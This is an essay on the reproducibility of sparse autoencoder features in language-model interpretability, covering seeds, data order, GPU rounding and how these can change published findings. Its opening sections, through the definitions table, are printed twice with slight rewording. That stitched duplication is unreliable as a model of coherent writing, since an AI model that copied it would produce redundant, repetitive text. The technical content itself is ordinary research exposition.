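# Reproducibility of sparse autoencoder features across random seeds, data order and hardware

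## What is being reproduced when a feature dictionary is trained again

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one to try to split those activations into parts that a person can interpret. Each part is called a latent, and the vectors that the latents contribute make up the SAE's dictionary. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can end up with quite different dictionaries. Researchers who use SAEs disagree about how this affects the claims they base on them.

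A researcher who trains an SAE again may not find the same latents, even with the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained two SAEs of 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. Only the random seed, which determines the initial weights, differed. Latent 12,314 of the first SAE was explained as representing abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The matching procedure paired it with latent 6,024 of the second, whose explanation concerned single characters inside longer, often non-English words, and the two vectors were close to perpendicular. Paulo and Belrose chose this extreme case for its contrast, but across the whole dictionary only 42 percent of latents had a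 close counterpart in the other run.

Whether the second researcher has failed to reproduce the finding depends on what the finding was and on what "reproduction" means, since the word is used for several quite different exercises.

### From activations to latents

When a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. Each number is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the causal condition that changing the neuron's activation must also affect the model's behaviour on each of those concepts.

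Researchers usually respond by looking for directions in activation space instead of single neurons. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in that space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects it. SAEs rest on a narrower hypothesis, that an activation is roughly a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set. If so, a network that learns to reconstruct activations from a few vectors at a time might find that set.

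An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $h$ and computes how strongly each latent fires. The decoder adds up the latents' vectors in those proportions to give a reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Here $z$ holds one number per latent, $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of them to zero, and the columns of $W_{dec}$ are the dictionary. A latent is thus a pair of vectors: a row of $W_{enc}$, which decides when it fires, and a column of $W_{dec}$, which it adds to the reconstruction. The dictionary is overcomplete, with more vectors than the activation has dimensions. The classic training objective is

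$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total size of the latent activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents, but that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. With the penalty on total size, an SAE could shrink every activation and lengthen every decoder vector to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser. Standard training prevents this by holding each decoder vector at length one.

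SAE types differ mainly in how they get sparsity:

- ReLU SAEs use the objective above, with a $\sigma$ that replaces negative values by zero. Because the penalty falls on size, a latent can fire too weakly even when its feature is plainly there.
- TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latent activations for each token. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for instance, mostly work with $k = 64$ and 16,384 latents, so at most 64 dictionary vectors rebuild any one activation.
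- BatchTopK SAEs apply the budget to a whole batch. For $B$ tokens they keep the $Bk$ largest activations, wherever those fall, so that a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold takes over, and a token's latents no longer depend on which other tokens share its batch.

Some latents are dead, meaning that they never fire, or almost never. Barez and colleagues give a firing rate below 0.01 percent of inputs as one possible cut-off, and estimate that 10 to 50 percent of the latents in a poorly tuned SAE are dead. Unlucky initial weights can cause this, and so can too strong a sparsity penalty early in training. A common repair is to restart dead latents on inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the weights instead of the firing rate to define dead latents, and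 counts a latent as alive if the cosine similarity of its encoder and decoder vectors exceeds 0.1. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Anyone who reports the share of latents that returned after retraining has to decide whether to include dead ones in the total, so the definition can affect the result.

Researchers use a language model to label the live latents, because 32,768 are too many to label by hand. Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write a short explanation of each latent from 40 text samples on which it fired, drawn from the whole range of its activations. To score an explanation, they gave it to the same model with 100 sequences on which the latent fired and 100 on which it did not, and had the model sort them. The detection score is the share it sorted correctly, so guessing scores about 0.5. The average over their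 SAEs was 0.72, and a quarter of explanations scored above 0.8. The Supreme Court explanation, at 0.865, is therefore good, while its counterpart's, at 0.56, is barely better than guessing.

A high detection score means that the sentence predicts when the latent fires, but it is weaker evidence that the latent corresponds to anything the model uses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) argues that high aggregate scores do not by themselves guarantee that an SAE has recovered learned, computationally relevant features, and recommends routine comparison with randomised networks. So the first researcher cannot settle the matter by citing the score of 0.865.

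### Four exercises under one name

The second researcher could be doing any of four things.

An **exact rerun** repeats training with the original code, data and seed. If nothing else varies, latent 12,314 will have the same weights and the same index as before. Parallel hardware can prevent this even with a fixed seed. An exact rerun checks that the published procedure produces the published SAE. It gives little evidence about whether the model contains a feature for country names in case citations, because it would also reproduce the effects of any bug in the code. If the original run was unseeded, nobody can rerun it exactly.

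In **new-seed retraining**, the model, data, code and settings stay the same, and only the random draws change. Most of the dispute is about this kind of retraining. Paulo and Belrose used a strict version, changing only the initial weights and keeping even the order of the data fixed. Other studies let more of the randomness vary.

In **independent retraining**, the second researcher collects activations on different text, writes a new implementation from the description in the paper, or both. If a latent does not reappear, the seed is only one possible cause. The new text may contain hardly any court citations, for example, in which case a latent for them would do little to reduce the SAE's training loss.

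A **test by another method** checks the claim without using an SAE. If the claim is that this layer of Pythia encodes whether a token is a country name in a case citation, the second researcher can label examples and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly. Researchers have already found features without SAEs. Barez and colleagues discuss one of them, the refusal direction, a direction in activation space that researchers can use to make a chat model more or less likely to decline a request. They caution that finding one direction that works does not show that it is the only one, or that it captures everything about how the model represents refusal. The same caution applies to SAE latents.

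### What the official definitions cover

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent computational results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, "each of which has obtained its own data".

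The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Under its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), an independent group reproduces a result when it obtains it with the original authors' artifacts, such as their code and data, and replicates it when it uses artifacts it developed completely independently. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Until 2020, ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. It swapped them to agree with other sciences, so older computing papers may use each word in the other's current sense.

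Neither scheme had SAEs in view, and the fit is uneven.

| Exercise | National Academies | ACM |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Reproducibility | Repeatability for the original team, reproducibility for another team |
| New-seed retraining | Reproducibility, but only if the seed is not one of the conditions that must stay the same | Repeatability or reproducibility, if the random draw counts as part of the procedure |
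| Independent retraining | Replicability if the data are new; no word for new code on the old data | Replicability if the code is new; no clear word for the authors' code on new data |
| Test by another method | Replicability at a stretch, since the summary definition speaks of "similar methods" | Replicability at a stretch, if the probe counts as measuring the same thing |

The definitions work least well for the row that matters most here, a changed seed. Changing the seed involves no new data, so it is not replication in the National Academies' sense. Whether it is reproduction depends on whether the seed is part of the method. If it is, like the value of $k$, then changing it changes the method, and a different dictionary is unsurprising. If the seed is an arbitrary detail that readers shouldn't have to care about, the results should be consistent. I think the second reading is the natural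 one for most published claims, because papers report that a model has, for example, a Supreme Court feature without limiting the claim to one seed.

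## What is being reproduced when a feature dictionary is trained again

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, hoping to split those activations into parts a person can interpret. Each part is called a latent, and the vectors that the latents contribute make up the SAE's dictionary. Training starts from random weights, and two SAEs that differ only in those starting weights can end up with quite different dictionaries. Researchers disagree about how this affects the claims they base on SAEs.

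A feature found in one SAE may have no close counterpart when the SAE is trained again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained two SAEs of 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. Only the seed differed, the number that starts the pseudo-random generator and so fixes the initial weights. Latent 12,314 of the first SAE was explained as representing abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The matching procedure paired it with latent 6,024 of the second, whose explanation concerned single characters inside longer, often non-English words, and the two vectors were close to perpendicular. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it is an extreme case, but across the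 whole dictionary only 42 percent of latents had a close counterpart in the other run.

Whether the second researcher has failed to reproduce the finding depends on what the finding was and on what "reproduction" means, since the word covers several quite different exercises.

### From activations to latents

When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. Each number is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds the causal condition that changing the neuron's activation must also affect the model's behaviour on each of those concepts.

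The usual response is to look for directions in activation space instead of single neurons. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in that space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects it. SAEs rest on the narrower hypothesis that an activation is roughly a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set. If so, a network that learns to reconstruct activations from a few vectors at a time might find those directions.

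An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $h$ and computes how strongly each latent fires. The decoder adds up the latents' vectors in those proportions to give a reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Here $z$ holds one number per latent, $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of them to zero, and the columns of $W_{dec}$ are the dictionary. A latent is thus a pair of vectors: a row of $W_{enc}$, which decides when it fires, and a column of $W_{dec}$, which it adds to the reconstruction. The dictionary is overcomplete, with more vectors than the activation has dimensions. The classic training objective is

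$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The squared term penalises reconstruction error. The other term penalises the total size of the latent activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the squared term. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents, but that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. With a penalty on total size, an SAE could shrink every activation and lengthen every decoder vector to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser. Standard training prevents this by fixing the length of each decoder vector at one.

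SAE types differ mainly in how they get sparsity:

- ReLU SAEs use the objective above, with a $\sigma$ that replaces negative values by zero. Because the penalty falls on size, a latent can fire too weakly even when its feature is plainly there.
- TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latent activations for each token. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for instance, mostly work with $k = 64$ and 16,384 latents, so at most 64 dictionary vectors rebuild any one activation.
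- BatchTopK SAEs apply the budget to a whole batch. For $B$ tokens they keep the $Bk$ largest activations, wherever those fall, so that a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold takes over, and a token's latents no longer depend on which other tokens share its batch.

Some latents in a trained SAE are dead, meaning that they never or almost never fire. Barez and colleagues give a firing rate below 0.01 percent as one possible cut-off, and say the share of dead latents in a poorly tuned SAE can be as high as 10 to 50 percent. Unlucky initial weights or too strong a sparsity penalty early in training can cause this. A common repair is to restart dead latents on inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Definitions vary, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the weights instead of the firing rate,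 counting a latent as alive if the cosine similarity of its encoder and decoder vectors exceeds 0.1. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The definition matters for reproduction because anyone who reports the share of latents that returned has to decide whether to include dead ones in the denominator.

Researchers use a language model to label the live latents, because 32,768 is too many to label by hand. Paulo and Belrose showed Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 text samples for each latent, drawn from the whole range of its activations, and had it write a short explanation. To score the explanation, they gave it to the same model with 100 sequences on which the latent fired and 100 on which it did not, and had the model sort them. The detection score is the share sorted correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average over their explanations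 was 0.72, and a quarter scored above 0.8. The Supreme Court explanation is therefore a good one, at 0.865, while its counterpart's explanation, at 0.56, is barely better than guessing.

A high detection score means that the sentence predicts when the latent fires. It is weaker evidence that the latent corresponds to anything the model uses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) argues that high aggregate scores do not by themselves guarantee that an SAE has recovered learned, computationally relevant features, and recommends routine comparison with randomised baselines. So the first researcher cannot settle the matter by citing the 0.865.

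### Four exercises under one name

The second researcher could be doing any of four things.

An exact rerun trains the SAE again with the original code, data and seed. If everything is controlled, latent 12,314 will have the same weights and the same number in the new SAE, though parallel hardware can change the result even with a fixed seed. An exact rerun checks that the published procedure produces the published SAE. It provides little evidence about whether the model contains a feature for country names in case citations. If the original run was unseeded, its random draws were neither fixed nor recorded, so nobody can rerun it exactly.

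New-seed retraining keeps the model, data, code and settings the same and changes only the random draws. Most of the dispute is about this kind of retraining. Paulo and Belrose used a strict version of it, in which they also kept the order of the data fixed and changed only the initial weights.

Independent retraining changes more than the seed. A second researcher collects activations on different text, writes a new implementation from the paper's description, or does both. If a latent doesn't reappear, the seed is only one possible cause. For example, the new text may contain so few court citations that an SAE gains little by using a latent for them.

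The second researcher can also test a claim about the model without using an SAE. If the claim is that this layer of Pythia encodes whether a token is a country name in a case citation, they can label some examples and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as its input. Researchers have found features this way. Barez and colleagues discuss the refusal direction, a direction in activation space along which researchers can push a chat model towards or away from declining a request. They caution that finding one direction that works does not show that it is the only one, or that it captures everything about how the model represents refusal. The same caution applies to SAE latents.

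### What the official definitions cover

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent computational results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, "each of which has obtained its own data".

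The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, distinguishes reproducing a result from replicating it. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), an independent group reproduces a result when it obtains it with the original authors' artifacts, such as their code and data, and replicates it when it uses artifacts it developed completely independently. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Until 2020, ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. It swapped them to agree with other sciences, so the same word can mean opposite things in older and newer computing papers.

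Neither scheme had SAEs in view, and the fit is uneven.

| Exercise | National Academies | ACM |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Reproducibility | Repeatability for the original team, reproducibility for another team |
| New-seed retraining | Reproducibility, but only if the seed is not one of the conditions that must stay the same | Repeatability or reproducibility, if the random draw counts as part of the procedure |
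| Independent retraining | Replicability if the data are new; no word for new code on the old data | Replicability if the team builds everything itself; no clear word for the authors' code on new data |
| Test by another method | Replicability at a stretch, since the short definition speaks of "similar methods" | Replicability at a stretch, if the probe counts as measuring the same thing |

Retraining with a new seed matters most here, but the definitions handle it worst. It isn't replication in the National Academies' sense, because it involves no new data. Whether it counts as reproduction depends on whether the seed is part of the method. If it is, like the value of $k$, then a different dictionary is unsurprising. If the seed is an arbitrary detail, the results ought to be consistent. Most published claims seem to treat it as arbitrary, reporting, for example, that a model has a Supreme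 Court feature without specifying the seed.

The National Academies expect a reproduced result to match the original numbers exactly in many cases, but they consider agreement "within an accepted range of variation" enough for some questions. They name deep learning among the fields where the proper range is still a research problem. They also warn that exact agreement does not guarantee correctness, since an undetected bug produces the same wrong answer twice. For steps that nobody can repeat exactly, they recommend that researchers share the outputs. For an SAE, this means releasing the trained weights, which lets anyone examine latent 12,314 without training anything. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) requires only that results agree within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment and that any differences leave the paper's main claims unchanged. This standard is sensible,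 but applying it to an SAE requires deciding whether the main claim was about a latent or about the model.

### Why the number of a latent means nothing

The second researcher cannot find the same feature by looking up latent 12,314 in the new SAE, even if the new SAE has learned exactly the same dictionary.

Take a trained SAE and swap latents 5 and 9, exchanging their encoder rows, their biases and their decoder columns. Every reconstruction stays as it was, because the decoder only adds up contributions and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The same goes for any reshuffling. If $P$ is the matrix that permutes the latents, the shuffled SAE computes

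$$W_{dec}P^{\top}\sigma\big(P(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})\big) + b_{dec} = W_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}) + b_{dec}$$

The two sides are equal because permuting the latents before applying $\sigma$ gives the same result as permuting them afterward, and $P^{\top}$ then undoes $P$. This holds for ReLU, which acts on each latent separately, and for TopK, which depends only on which activations are largest. An SAE with 32,768 latents has 32,768! equivalent orderings, a number more than 130,000 digits long. They all have the same loss, and the random starting weights determine which one a run reaches.

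Paulo and Belrose note that in a ReLU network, one can also multiply a latent's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same number without changing what the network computes. Fixing the length of the decoder vectors removes this freedom. The latents can still be permuted, so every comparison of two runs has to start by working out which latents might correspond.

A latent's number therefore identifies it only within one file of weights. A researcher who retrains the dictionary has to search for the corresponding latent by its content, and needs a rule for what counts as a match.

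### What has to come back

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ask whether the latents themselves recur across runs. They count two dictionaries as equivalent only when reordering and rescaling the vectors of one produces the other. Real runs only approximate this, so they measure how close a pair of runs comes, and they want researchers to report the result alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Steering a model with a latent, or deleting one to see the effect, relies on the latent being reasonably well defined across runs. They do not claim that consistency is sufficient, since two runs can agree closely on a dictionary whose explanations are plausible but unfaithful to the model.

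Gerasimov and colleagues ask what has happened when a latent does not reappear after retraining. Its direction may be absent from the new dictionary, or the new SAE may cover the same region of activation space with different vectors. In the second case, no single latent matches the old one, but the vectors from both runs span the same subspace, meaning that adding multiples of either set of vectors can produce the same results.

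Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space, not as an exhaustive list of the features that the model truly uses. On that view, a second run may divide the space differently without either run being wrong, but a researcher can still hope to reproduce the conclusions drawn with the dictionary's help. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, reports something like this. Matched dictionary vectors from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, yet the paper's measure of causal localisation in the network was stable. The comparison is imperfect because the paper measured the stability of localisation across separately trained physics networks, but the similarity of dictionary vectors across SAEs trained on the same network.

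Whether the Supreme Court latent was reproduced depends on which of these standards we use. If the same latent must return, the second run failed to reproduce it. If the subspace is enough, we don't know until someone checks whether the new dictionary's vectors span the old direction. If only the conclusion has to return, the answer depends on whether the first researcher meant to claim that this SAE has such a latent or that Pythia distinguishes country names in case citations from other abbreviations.

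## How initialisation, data order and hardware make runs differ

Two researchers who both retrain an SAE "with a new seed" may be changing different things. The seed may set only the starting weights in one codebase but also the data order in another. Even with the same seed, results can differ because parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

### The random draws in one training run

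When a researcher trains the SAE that has the Supreme Court latent from scratch, the code first gives every weight a random value. A common method is to draw each decoder vector as a random direction, scale it to length one and copy it into the encoder, so that each latent starts out detecting the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. At this point latent 12,314 is one of 32,768 arbitrary directions and is unrelated to court citations.

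The code then shuffles or samples documents from a corpus and runs the language model on them to collect activation vectors. If training stops before the corpus runs out, a different shuffle changes which documents the SAE is trained on, as well as their order. Paulo and Belrose avoided this in their main comparison by training both SAEs on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, which was also Pythia's training corpus.

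Neighbouring tokens come from the same document and tend to have related activations, so batches taken in reading order would each cover only a few subjects. Many implementations therefore keep a large buffer of activation vectors from many documents. The code shuffles the buffer, takes batches from it and refills it as it empties. Each shuffle puts the vectors in a new random order.

Reviving dead latents can also involve chance. Some training code restarts a dead latent on an input picked at random, with higher odds for inputs with larger reconstruction errors. The seed fixes the random number used for the pick, but the odds depend on the training so far. If two runs have already drifted apart, the same random number can restart the same latent on different inputs. Many TopK SAEs instead use an extra loss term that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones failed to reconstruct, which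 requires no random draw.

### What a seed fixes and what an unseeded run loses

A pseudo-random generator is deterministic, so the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers. The seed therefore fixes every draw, as long as the code requests them in the same order and the software hasn't changed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for starting weights in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They retrained language models from a public collection on a different type of GPU. For each released run they checked, one seed reproduced the published starting weights exactly.

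A typical training script uses several random number generators. PyTorch, the library in which most researchers write SAEs, has its own, as do Python and the numerical library NumPy. Seeding PyTorch does not seed the other two. Without a seed, PyTorch and NumPy each start from an unpredictable value, so unseeded runs differ. PyTorch does not guarantee that a seed will give the same numbers in future versions. NumPy guarantees this for its older generator, which `np.random.seed` controls, but not for the newer, recommended one.

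A generator also produces all its numbers in a single sequence, which can link draws that seem unrelated. If a script uses one generator to set the starting weights and then to shuffle the buffer, doubling the dictionary size uses more numbers on the weights, so the first shuffle starts later in the sequence and the data arrive in a different order. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a toolkit that deals with a similar problem in fine-tuning by resetting the seed at the start of every run, so that the batch order does not depend on how many runs came before. For an SAE, it is safest to use a separate generator, with its own recorded seed, for each kind of draw, so that a researcher can change the starting weights without changing the data order.

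Seeds can also fail to fix the data order when machines load the data differently. *UniMaia* (2026) describes a chess model whose training curves differed between the developers' own machines and a university's servers, even though they had seeded Python, NumPy and PyTorch. The developers suspect the data loading. One setup streamed the files while the other read local copies, which probably changed the order of examples within each file. Repeated runs in one place were nearly identical, and benchmark performance stayed highly consistent.

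If nobody sets or records a seed, the random draws are lost when the program exits. Researchers who have only the trained weights then can't rerun training from the same starting weights with a different data order to test whether a particular latent depends on its initialisation. Saving the starting weights and the sequence of documents would preserve most of this information even without a seed. Chang and colleagues could check the starting weights only because the original developers had released them.

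### Why the same seed can give different weights

Computers round most of the numbers they store. In single precision, a format with 24 significant binary digits, the next number above 1 is $1 + 2^{-23}$. Adding $2^{-24}$ to 1 gives a value exactly halfway between them, and the usual rule for ties rounds it back down to 1. So the result of adding three numbers depends on which two come first:

$$(1 + 2^{-24}) + 2^{-24} = 1, \qquad 1 + (2^{-24} + 2^{-24}) = 1 + 2^{-23}$$

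The two answers differ by about one part in eight million. Language models often run in bfloat16, a coarser format in which the next number above 1 is $1 + 2^{-7}$, so rounding errors can be far larger.

Training an SAE consists largely of computing long sums. The gradient for one weight, for example, is a sum of contributions from every token in the batch. In a parallel reduction, a GPU splits such a sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums. The result contains rounding error, but it is the same every time if the numbers are always grouped the same way.

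Some GPU programs don't fix the order in which they add numbers. With atomic additions, each thread adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The hardware ensures that no contribution is lost, but the order depends on which thread finishes first, and that can change from run to run. This could easily happen when training TopK SAEs, because many tokens in a batch may activate the same latent, and code that processes only the active latents has to add all of those tokens' contributions to one decoder vector's gradient.

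Results can also vary with the GPU program, or kernel, used for a matrix multiplication, because each kernel may group the additions differently. GPU libraries contain several kernels for the same multiplication and choose one according to the size of the matrices and the model of GPU. Some libraries can also time the candidates at the start and keep the fastest, so a momentary slowdown may lead to a different choice. When several GPUs share the work, each computes a gradient from its part of the batch. The GPUs then add these gradients together, in a grouping that depends on how many GPUs there are and how they communicate.

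Hardware and batching can also affect the SAE's training data, because the activations come from running a language model. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compares a model's output on three types of NVIDIA GPU when it always picks the most probable next token. This method uses no random numbers, so in principle the seed has no effect. If two runs on one GPU still differ, the cause is how the system grouped and scheduled the inputs. A researcher who recomputes activations on another GPU, or with a different batch size, may therefore train the SAE on slightly different numbers. Storing the activations on disk removes this source of variation, but 8 billion activation vectors take up a lot of space.

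### How training amplifies small differences

A difference of one part in eight million would hardly matter if it stayed that size, but it may grow, depending on the shape of the loss.

It helps to start with data order, where the mathematics is simple. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $L_A$ and $L_B$ the losses on two batches. A step of gradient descent on batch A followed by one on batch B gives, approximately,

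$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta - \eta\nabla L_A - \eta\nabla L_B + \eta^2 H_B\nabla L_A$$

where $H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_B$, a measure of its curvature. The last term arises because the step on A has moved the weights to a place where B's gradient is different. In the opposite order the last term is $\eta^2 H_A\nabla L_B$, which is generally not the same. Each swap has a small effect, but with a non-convex loss, which can have many separate low points, a small displacement can send training towards a different one.

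The order of training examples can by itself determine what a network learns, as LeDoux (2026) shows in *The Order Is The Message*. He trained networks on modular arithmetic and varied only the order of the examples. Networks trained with either of two orders that stayed the same in every pass reached 99.5 percent accuracy on test problems, while reshuffling the data in every pass led to 0.30 percent after 5,000 passes. The result comes from a single-author preprint on a toy task, and the successful orders had hundreds of passes to build up their effect. An SAE usually trains for only one or a few passes over shuffled data, so it would be a mistake to expect effects of this size.

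Training amplifies rounding differences in the same way. In 2020, *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* reported that image classifiers with the same starting weights and the same sequence of batches came out different when trained on a GPU. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much each source of randomness contributes. For each source, they trained 100 copies of a 14-layer image classifier, varying only that source. Pairs of networks with different starting weights disagreed on 10.7 percent of test images. Pairs that differed only because of nondeterministic operations in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks, disagreed on 10.5 percent. When all the sources varied at once, the figure was again 10.7 percent.

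The sources of variation have such similar effects because almost any disturbance is enough to make runs differ. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that single precision allows. After three passes over the data, the altered network was 41.3 percent accurate and the unaltered one 30.9 percent. Both finished at nearly the same accuracy, about 90 percent, but across many such runs the one-bit change produced roughly as much variation as a new set of starting weights. Even networks that trained identically for the first 50 of 500 passes before they began to differ ended up almost as varied.

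Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Their short post-training runs, which started from the same base model with the same seed, had equal losses for two steps and then differed from step 3. They also trained three copies of a 1-billion-parameter model from identical starting weights, with the same seed, code and data. After one step, almost all the weight matrices differed by a few parts in a million. Differences took between 7 and 26 steps to appear in the logged loss, which has four digits. By step 100 the weights were about 2 percent apart. Running the copies on separate machines with the same GPU model, instead of on the same machine, made little difference.

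A full rerun diverged much more. After 69,369 steps, the distance between its weights and the original's was 94 percent of the distance between two runs with different seeds. Some trace of the shared start remained, as the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was 0.11, compared with 0.0004 for runs with different seeds.

SAEs may not be this sensitive. Summers and Dinneen found the instability only in networks with more than one layer. A linear classifier has a convex loss, with a single lowest value, and after a one-bit change its weights stayed close to those of the original run throughout training. An SAE has two layers of weights and a non-convex loss with many local optima, which Paulo and Belrose give as the reason that seeds disagree. An SAE could therefore amplify small changes, but it is far shallower than a 14-layer classifier or a language model. It also has no attention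 layers, and Chang and colleagues suspect the backward pass of attention as the main source of the differences after one step, though they did not isolate it.

The TopK rule could amplify the effect of rounding differences. If two latents have almost equal activations for a token and only one can be among the largest 64, a rounding difference may decide which one is selected. The selected latent contributes to the reconstruction and receives a gradient, while the other does neither. A ReLU latent near its threshold contributes almost nothing whether it is just above or just below, so the same rounding difference has a smaller immediate effect on the reconstruction. Experiments are needed to determine how often such near-ties occur and whether later training undoes their effects.

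### Deterministic settings and their limits

Calling `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes PyTorch use deterministic versions of operations where they exist, and raise an error for operations that are known to be nondeterministic and have no such version. Setting `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark` to `False` stops cuDNN from choosing a kernel by timing the candidates. For matrix multiplication on NVIDIA GPUs, users may also need to set the environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` before the program starts.

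Turning off this nondeterminism slows training somewhat, because atomic additions and timed algorithm selection exist to make it faster. Summers and Dinneen report a slowdown of about 15 percent for cuDNN in their setup. An SAE uses a different mix of operations, so its slowdown could be larger or smaller. They also note that a researcher can turn this kind of randomness off but cannot seed it, so there is no way to repeat a particular nondeterministic run.

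Deterministic settings make a run repeatable on the same hardware with the same software. Results can still differ between two types of GPU, because each type may use its own kernels, and these can group additions differently even if each kernel is repeatable. Changing the number of GPUs or the version of PyTorch can have the same effect. The settings also can't control kernels that researchers write themselves, which some SAE libraries use to speed up sparse operations. To get identical results everywhere, a programmer would have to fix the order of every addition that affects them.

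For this reason many projects accept partial reproducibility. The toolkit behind the *Technical Manual* seeds every random draw but leaves GPU operations nondeterministic, so its users can reproduce the text and the train-test split exactly, but not necessarily every trained weight. This seems a reasonable compromise for an SAE whose developers release the weights. If they don't, anyone who wants to examine latent 12,314 itself needs an exact rerun, which may justify the 15 percent penalty.

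### Interpretability results that moved

Differences of this kind can change the conclusion of an interpretability experiment as well as its exact numbers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied interventions, in which a researcher replaces part of a model's activations and looks at how the output changes. An intervention can produce the expected answer through a route that the model never uses on ordinary text. To test whether detectors can spot this, they planted hidden routes in several models and scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

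Liu and Chen then repeated one experiment on GPT-2, a small language model, with the same code and seed on another GPU. The AUROC of one detector fell from 0.72, which is moderately useful, to 0.51, which is no better than guessing. Their own main detector fell from 0.86 to 0.76. In the first run, 246 of the 1,024 successful interventions worked through a planted route, compared with 66 of 853 in the second.

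Those counts help to explain the scores, because the two GPUs produced different sets of successful interventions and each AUROC therefore describes a different group of cases. Another measure, which covered all the interventions, successful or not, hardly changed for Liu and Chen's detectors. They attribute the differences to two steps in their method, a matrix decomposition and the training of intervention directions. Their remedy is to report averages over many configurations instead of results for single ones. The comparison covers one experiment, run once on each GPU, so it can't separate the effect of the hardware from any variation between runs on the same GPU.

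The seed can also matter for linear probes, which are much simpler than SAEs. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on checkpoints of a language model to see when various distinctions become detectable during its training. On average over four seeds, probes could detect moral differences that depend on combinations of words by step 5,000, after sentiment (step 2,000) and before grammatical errors (step 6,000). For single seeds, the step for these moral differences ranged from 4,000 to 7,000. A researcher who ran only the seed that gave 7,000 could have concluded that they become detectable after grammatical errors.

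The study uses a fixed seed, 42, to divide the examples into training and test sets. This is good practice, but seeding the split does not by itself fix the probe's starting weights. Readers learn little from a reported seed unless they also know which random draws it controlled.

### Agreement that comes from a shared seed

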